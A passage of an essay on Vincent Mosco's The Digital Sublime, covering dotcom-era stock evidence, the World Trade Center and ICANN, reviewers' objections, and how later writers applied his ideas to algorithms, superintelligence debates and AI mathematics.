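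Some of the best evidence for Mosco's argument concerns company names. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied companies that changed to internet-related "dotcom" names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares rose by about 74 percent more than market movements would explain. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business online, and it did not fade in the following months. Cooper, Rau and others later found that companies' shares also rose when they dropped the dotcom name after the crash. Changing a name brings in no revenue by itself, so investors seem to have valued the association with the internet during the boom and its removal after the crash.

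Investors still gave some weight to substance. Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com?*, found that share prices rose significantly more when a company combined its new name with other strategic moves. Neither result shows why people bought. A trader who thought the new name was silly, but expected others to fall for it, would also have bought. Gregory Reece-Smith, who reviewed the book in First Monday's *FM Reviews* (2004), was preparing a company's share offering just before the crash. At a meeting with the investment banker, they discussed adding "dot-com" to the company's name because "this would ensure success", but decided against it. Reece-Smith tells this as an example of how far belief in the new order had spread through finance, but the people at the meeting could have considered the name without sharing that belief, as long as they thought investors held it.

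Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, found the same calculation on a much larger scale. They examined the holdings that 53 hedge-fund managers reported to the US government between 1998 and 2000. These managers were more heavily invested in expensive technology stocks than the market as a whole, although they were among its most sophisticated investors, who in textbook theory should sell overpriced shares until the price comes down. Their exposure relative to the market's peaked in September 1999, six months before the crash. They tended to sell individual stocks before those fell and to move into others that were still rising. A portfolio copying their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5 percent a quarter.

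The managers had good reason to ride the bubble. The largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion, and the companies on the Nasdaq were worth over $5 trillion, so no fund could bring prices down alone. A manager who bet against the bubble too early lost money while everyone else made it. Tiger Management, which held the fewest technology shares among the large funds, closed before the bubble burst.

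Betting against a share was also difficult. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less, so someone must be willing to lend them. In March 2000 the electronics company 3Com sold 5 percent of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of pocket computers, and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders. Each 3Com share would bring its owner about one and a half Palm shares. On Palm's first day of trading, it closed at $95 and 3Com at $82, although a 3Com share included a claim on more than $140 worth of Palm. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler (2003) showed that the gap lasted for months because there were so few Palm shares to borrow. Brunnermeier and Nagel point out that such obstacles explain why funds did not bet against technology shares, but not why they owned so many.

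The Palm case is also evidence against Mosco's contrast between belief and ignorance. Someone who truly believed in pocket computers could have bought Palm more cheaply through 3Com, and got the rest of 3Com free. The people who paid $95 may have believed in a new world, but they had also overlooked this simple arithmetic.

Surveys give more direct evidence of what ordinary investors thought. Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2003) analysed polls of American households with at least $10,000 in savings and investments. In early 2000 these households expected the market to return about 16 percent over the next year, which looks like faith in the boom, but about half also said that shares were overvalued. This group apparently expected prices to rise further before they fell, much as the hedge funds did.

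Pástor and Veronesi (2006) pose the most serious challenge to the idea of a mania in *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?* They answer "not necessarily", because more uncertainty about a growing company's growth rate makes the company more valuable, as Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) explains in plain words. Suppose investors want a return of 12 percent a year, and a company's dividend will grow by 6 percent a year for ever. The standard formula divides the next dividend by the difference between the two rates, so the share is worth about 17 times the dividend. If growth is instead equally likely to be 2 percent or 10 percent, the average is still 6 percent, but the share is worth 10 times the dividend in the bad case and 50 times in the good one, or 30 times on average. It is therefore reasonable for investors to pay 30 times the dividend,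 although about half the time they will lose most of their money.

Pástor and Veronesi used a fuller model, in which investors are unsure how profitable a company will be on average. They calculated how much uncertainty would justify Nasdaq prices at the peak, and found the amount plausible because it would also explain why prices swung so violently. Since they worked backward from the prices, their result shows that the prices could have been reasonable, not that investors reasoned this way. The model cannot account for Palm. It also does not rule out a role for myth, because it does not explain why people thought enormous profits were possible in the first place. The stories Mosco collected may have helped to persuade them.

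In his 2005 article, Mosco blames the telecommunications crash on deregulation, above all the US Telecommunications Act of 1996, and on fraud, as well as on myth. The telephone company WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, and US government reports repeated the claim. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated at the time that traffic was only about doubling each year. Companies laid fibre for demand that did not exist, and 95 percent of the capacity went unused. George Gilder, one of the contributors to the Magna Carta, had promoted the fibre company Global Crossing, which reached a value of $30 billion before its shares lost 99 percent. Mosco can show here that a belief about the internet led companies to lay cable, but that belief was an ordinary factual error and could have done the same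 damage without any sense of the sublime.

Mosco was too gloomy about what would follow. He mocked the slogan "if you build it, they will come" and cited a forecast that at best a third of US households would have broadband by 2006, but the Pew Research Center found that 42 percent of adults had it at home by the spring of that year. He also quoted the writer Michael Lewis, who defended the boom by arguing, correctly as it turned out, that the spare fibre was "not a total waste: we will need it one day soon".

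### The World Trade Center

In the last chapter, Mosco turns from stories about the end of geography to the World Trade Center, a short distance from where he grew up. He calls it the "first genuinely utopian space of the information age" (quoted in Wegenstein). Mosco retells the story in *Strange Topography* (2006). The planners wanted finance and information to replace manufacturing and small trade in Lower Manhattan, and he argues that they were acting on the idea of a post-industrial society before Daniel Bell had developed it into a theory.

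For forty years, the World Trade Center site had been Radio Row, a district of electronics businesses that, by Mosco's figure, employed about 30,000 people. David Rockefeller, whose Chase Manhattan bank had its headquarters nearby, led the campaign to replace it, and his brother Nelson supported him as governor of New York. They worked through the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, a public body that could take land without answering to voters. In 1962 the shopkeepers held a mock funeral, with their leader Oscar Nadel in a coffin. The towers' architect, Minoru Yamasaki, said of Radio Row that "there was not a single building worth saving". The consulting firm McKinsey warned that the towers would be hard to fill, because international businesses were dispersing and had little need of a central building. Mosco says the project's supporters refused to publish the report and pressed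 for a different conclusion.

Mosco thinks McKinsey was right. Nelson Rockefeller had to fill floors with state employees, and other tenants' rents were heavily subsidised. Internet companies revived the area in the late 1990s, but on the day before the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lower Manhattan had 8.9 million square feet of empty offices. Cubitt, who found this the richest chapter of the book, calls the centre "the architectural equivalent of the dot.com crash". The comparison is imperfect, because the centre's finances had improved a good deal by the end. In July 2001 the developer Larry Silverstein and his partners took a 99-year lease on it for $3.2 billion.

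Mosco writes that criminals skimmed money from the fireproofing contracts and that poor fireproofing hastened the towers' collapse. But the federal investigation, which reported in 2005, found that the aircraft had knocked the fireproofing off the steel, and that the fireproofing's condition before the impact had not played a significant part.

The chapter is the book's best demonstration of studying myth and economic interests together. It shows how an idea about the future became a reason to clear Radio Row, a working neighbourhood, and who gained from it. But the World Trade Center might have been built without any myth. The Rockefellers had a bank and property to protect, and the Port Authority had a large surplus from tolls that, Mosco says, it did not want to spend on public transport. Mosco also reports a historian's suggestion that Radio Row could have grown into something like Silicon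 Valley, which nobody can test.

Mosco then compares how planners built the World Trade Center with how ICANN, the private non-profit corporation that manages internet names, is run. In 2000, internet users around the world elected five of its directors. One of them, the engineer Karl Auerbach, had to go to court to see the corporation's financial records. In October 2002, at a meeting in Shanghai, ICANN abolished the elected seats. Critics noted that few activists could afford the trip, and Mosco wonders whether this is what the "end of geography" means.

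Mosco presents ICANN's abolition of its elections as a response to Auerbach's victory in court. But ICANN's president had already proposed ending them in February 2002, before Auerbach sued. The comparison with the Port Authority holds in one important respect, since both bodies made public decisions with little public involvement. But ICANN had far less power, because it could not take people's shops as the Port Authority could.

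Mosco reported suggestions that the International Telecommunication Union would take over ICANN's role, but it did not. In 2016 the US government gave up its supervision of ICANN, and new rules let organised groups of companies, governments and users remove its directors. Internet users have not regained their direct vote.

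## What reviewers disputed, and the book's later use for AI

Most of the first reviewers liked *The Digital Sublime*. In *First Monday*, Reece-Smith called it "essential reading" for anyone who wondered how the dot-com frenzy came about. Cubitt, in *Leonardo*, praised Mosco for bringing the futurists back to "the sweat and strife of the real world", and Wegenstein, in *Culture Machine*, found the chapter on earlier technologies very convincing. IFTF counts Jun Gu's June 2005 review in the law journal *SCRIPTed* among the positive ones.

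In the same year the Association of Teachers of Advanced Composition and the journal *JAC* gave the book their Gary A. Olson award, according to the bookseller Powell's. A rhetoric prize suits a book largely about how other people wrote, but it is a little odd that writing teachers awarded it, because one reviewer complained about the prose. *Foreword* called Mosco's style "quantum", with arguments that "leap from sentence to sentence" and no traceable transitions. Mosco's treatment of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, which runs from quantum politics to missile defence, is an example. The media historian Dan Schiller found the book "very readable", but he worked in Mosco's field and later wrote the foreword to the memoir.

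### Who keeps a myth alive?

The Institute for the Future's reviewer was probably the historian Alex Soojung-Kim Pang, who was then writing about "the end of cyberspace". The reviewer accepts MacIntyre's idea that myths are living or dead, but argues that hundreds of millions of internet users kept this one alive by thinking of cyberspace as a place. This helped them picture where an online conversation was happening and find their way around websites, and it gave "some excitement and nobility" to waiting for a connection. Books such as *The Death of Distance* were "merely resources" for this. The reviewer compares the question to whether a religion is a set of holy texts or the people who live by them, and thinks Mosco studied the texts.

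The reviewer also complains that Mosco never mentions Howard Rheingold. In *The Virtual Community* (1993), Rheingold described the WELL, an early discussion service in the San Francisco area that he had used for years to talk with other members. His enthusiasm came from that experience, and his last chapter warned that companies and governments could use such networks for manipulation and surveillance. Leaving him out made the believers look more naive than they were.

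Mosco could reply that some believers have far more power than others. A user who pictured cyberspace as a place could do little about who owned the wires. Negroponte sent his letter to the Speaker of the House less than a year before Congress passed the Telecommunications Act. A historian has to know what powerful people believed in order to explain a law or the clearing of Radio Row.

That is a good reply on policy, but it does not support Mosco's claim about investors. Many investors were ordinary households, and a consultant's bestseller is poor evidence of what they thought. Mosco could have interviewed people about the internet, as Fischer did with people who remembered the first telephones.

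Mosco later supplied some of this evidence himself. In *Becoming Digital*, Mosco (2017) remembers going online for the first time in the early 1990s. As the first picture slowly rolled down the screen, he felt "a sudden surge of pleasure, entirely out of proportion to the banal content", which he calls "positively sublime". He had published an attack on the promises of videotex about ten years earlier, so he was already skeptical of the futurists. His memory supports the reviewer's view that using the machine could produce the awe.

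### Bodies and machines

Wegenstein thinks Mosco pays too little attention to the computer as a physical object and to its users' bodies. She is unconvinced by his brief remarks on "embodied physicality", his term for computers built into the physical world. She cites the German theorist Friedrich Kittler, who argued that the equipment of an age, such as the typewriter or the gramophone, determines what people can record and pass on. She also cites Mark Hansen, who holds that a digital image has no fixed form until a viewer's body gives it one. If Kittler and Hansen are right, someone who studies only what people said about computers will miss much of how the machines affected them.

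The book's subject strengthens this objection. Burke thought the sublime was partly physical, a tension of the nerves. Kurzweil, whom Mosco criticises, hoped to leave the body behind. Mosco answers that this is an old religious wish in a new form. That may be true, but it does not explain what a mind would lose without a body.

Mosco could reply that he did study material things, though of another kind, since his World Trade Center chapter is about land, rents, fireproofing and shopkeepers. Wegenstein partly accepts this. She calls Mosco a political economist and "no phenomenologist", meaning that he does not study experience from the inside, and she admires the chapter's turn to politics. Still, a history of who cleared Radio Row does not explain how a screen affects the person in front of it.

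### From the cloud to the metaverse

Mosco's later books partly answer Wegenstein's objection. *To the Cloud* (2014) is about cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and processing power in distant data centres. One chapter is called "Selling the cloud sublime". In a passage that Sullivan (2014) quotes in a review of the book, Mosco places cloud computing in a "magical sublime phase", when visions of ending space, time and social divisions distract people from its duller long-term consequences. Sullivan thought Mosco's account of those consequences, which begins with the physical requirements that the word "cloud" conceals, was among the best parts of the book.

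In a chapter of *Becoming Digital* on the body, Mosco describes wearable and implanted sensors that measure how organs are working and send the results to a data centre. Insurers, advertisers and employers may want those results. Mosco also revises his 2004 estimate that it would take about fifty years to learn whether computers would disappear into everyday objects. By 2017 he was writing that digital technology was already withdrawing "into the woodwork of life" while its influence grew.

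Mosco also begins to discuss AI here. He describes two myths of the new internet. One is the singularity, the expected merging of people and machines. The other is the centuries-old promise of bringing objects to life, which he sees in the "intelligence" that companies claim to put into household devices. He thinks such stories ease people's fear of rapid change. His practical concerns are that AI, combined with large stores of data, can help decide who gets a mortgage or an organ transplant and who is likely to commit a crime, and that automation threatens jobs.

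The warning about decisions was a good one. The Dutch tax authority had been using a risk-scoring system to select childcare-benefit claims for checks. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents, many of them from immigrant families, of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. This could happen without anyone believing in the singularity, and it is an example of the "banal" power Mosco had written about for years.

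Reviewers of *Becoming Digital* disagreed over whether Mosco was exposing a myth or telling one. Elena Maceviciute (2018), in *Information Research*, says the book takes apart Kurzweil's story, in which digital technology is too powerful and too benign for resistance to make sense. She can hardly believe any device could take over even one percent of the ethical judgments people make at work, although employers may think otherwise. The blog review *Mosco and Myth* says Mosco's own story has the same shape as the one he attacks. In it, technology is "powerful, malign, and (almost) irresistible", and people must act before it is too late. Mosco does propose a way out, by running data networks as public utilities, like water or electricity. But the review is right that he sometimes describes companies' power over people's data as nearly inescapable.

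In *The Smart City in a Digital World* (2019), Mosco applied the idea to cities that use sensors and data to manage traffic, energy and policing. Fuchs calls the smart city one of the digital sublimes of its time. Mosco preferred projects led by citizens, such as Barcelona's, and ended the book with a manifesto that includes the principle that data belong to the people who produce them. The book says little about AI, which its index lists on only two pages. In *Into the Metaverse* (2023), Mosco turned to the metaverse, the virtual worlds after which Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta.

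His scepticism about both subjects proved sound. In 2020 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, abandoned its plan for a smart district in Toronto. Meta's division for virtual and augmented reality lost more than $13 billion in 2022 alone, and few people moved their work or social lives into its virtual world. By the time the metaverse article appeared, in June 2023, public excitement had moved to ChatGPT. Mosco finished his memoir just before he died in February 2024, and none of its twelve chapter titles mentions AI. Other writers have had to decide how his ideas apply to AI.

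### Awe at algorithms

*Deconstructing the algorithmic sublime* (Ames, 2018) introduced a group of articles in the journal *Big Data & Society* that tried to dispel the awe around algorithms. Ames argues that technologists and the public often understand algorithms only partially, which encourages them to see algorithms as "black boxes" that no one can interpret or regulate, although social scientists have found otherwise.

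Mosco argues that awe leads people to expect too much of a technology. Ames sees a further danger, which is that awe also leads them to give up trying to control it. This is similar to Burke's idea that obscurity makes things more terrible.

Some of the obscurity is real, however. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, automatically sets billions of numbers, and developers cannot tell why the model gave a particular answer just by looking at them. Ames's point about regulation still holds. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials had shown what it did and which doses were dangerous. Regulators can test an AI system in a similar way, although it may be harder to anticipate everything people will use it for.

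### Superintelligence and the fear of catastrophe

Much recent writing about AI follows Mosco's argument, whether or not it uses his term. It is usually about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking. In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan criticizes technology leaders' talk of superintelligence as "a quasi-political forecast" that comes from "particular corridors of power" and owes little to scientific consensus. He argues that once people accept such AI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it. Mosco's complaint about Negroponte's word "unstoppable" applies here too, since companies decide whether to train these systems and governments decide whether to let them.

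O'Sullivan also finds it suspicious that the "loudest prophets" of superintelligence are building the systems they warn about. Their commercial interest is a reason to check what they say, but some warnings come from people without that interest. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Mosco's method has trouble with such cases. When Marconi praised radio, Mosco noted his commercial interest, and when the bishop of Washington agreed, Mosco took it as a sign of how far the myth had spread. If we explain every warning as either self-interest or the influence of a myth, no warning could count as evidence.

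Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, goes further than O'Sullivan. Thelot observes that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec imagine a paradise of intelligent machines, and that AI stories of this kind put a period of upheaval before that paradise. Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world have the same structure. Thelot concludes that the predicted catastrophe is "no different than the ones of yesteryears", and that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties.

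The resemblance is real, but the conclusion about policy does not follow from it. People can describe a real danger in the language of scripture. Past warnings about technology also have a mixed record. *Mosco and Myth* complains that Mosco collected only the hopeful stories about earlier inventions and ignored the frightening ones. The post's examples range from *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films, and two of them can be checked against later events. People once feared that criminals would use the telegraph to crash the American economy, which never happened. In 1926 a book on air warfare warned that modern industry's complexity made it vulnerable to air attack. In 1944 Allied bombers wrecked Germany's synthetic-fuel plants and left its air force short of petrol. Policy-makers also have to consider how bad an outcome would be. People insure their houses against fire although most houses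 never burn down, and a warning of catastrophe is likewise relevant to policy unless the probability is very low.

Mosco's theory can accommodate these fears better than his examples suggest, because Burke and Nye both described the sublime as a mix of fear and delight. People who speak of superintelligence with both hope and dread fit that description better than the optimistic Cairncross does.

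Someone can compare faith in AI to religion and still think the technology is important. Latzer (2025), a media scholar in Zurich, writes of a "techno-religious re-enchantment of society", but also compares the disruption from digitalisation with that caused by the printing press.

### What a record of failed promises can show

A reader of Mosco's history of the telegraph and radio will naturally doubt the next grand promise, which is reasonable up to a point. If one in twenty such promises comes true, someone who knows nothing else about a new one should give it a 5 percent chance. Evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the promise is true as if it is false would change the odds in its favour from 1:19 to 10:19, or about a 34 percent chance. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the chance to about 84 percent. The poor record sets the starting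 point, but it matters much less after two such pieces of evidence, and a sceptic who still says 5 percent is ignoring them.

In 1958, for example, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Neither had happened ten years later, and critics cited the predictions for decades as empty promises about AI. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859 ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which a computer had checked step by step ("Lean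 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Simon and Newell's date was far too early, much as Ralph Lee Smith's had been for the wired nation, but their failure did not mean that computers could never contribute to mathematics of this kind.

One of the friendliest reviews of Mosco's book makes a similar mistake. Reece-Smith wrote in 2004 that the internet had made "some changes but not of the revolutionary character" that its promoters had promised. This looked sensible after the crash, but Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and within about a decade most adults in rich countries carried a phone with internet access. The crash had shown that many companies were worth far less than investors had paid for them, but it was little evidence of how much people would eventually use the internet.

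None of Mosco's five earlier technologies can write a message or solve a problem, as generative AI can. In *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, the critical theorist David Berry (2025) argues that this difference is fundamental. Earlier media copied and circulated what people had made, he says, whereas generative AI produces new text, pictures and music itself. He calls this a "qualitative break", though he criticises the companies behind generative AI as severely as Mosco would have. If Berry is right, radio's failure to bring peace is a weak guide to what AI will be able to do.

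One of Berry's own examples, however, fits Mosco's political economy. People use software to generate endless background music, then set bots to "listen" to it on streaming services and collect the royalties. Berry reports an estimate that up to 10 percent of all streams in 2021 might have come from artificial listening. That figure predates ChatGPT and measures fake listeners, not machine-made music. The methods are new, but a political economist would recognise the scheme as fraud against a payment system that counts plays.

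The Riemann proof is strong evidence of what AI can do, and it undercuts one argument against superintelligence, that machines could not help with original mathematics. It is much weaker evidence for the promises Mosco attacked, because the ability to prove theorems does not determine who owns a machine, where it is located or what governments do with it. A mathematician employed by one company found the proof with that company's model. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, and the data centres that use them need land, electricity and local officials' permission. In *Becoming Digital*, Mosco wrote that China was the only remaining rival to the United States for control of digital systems. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, partly because it fears their military use.
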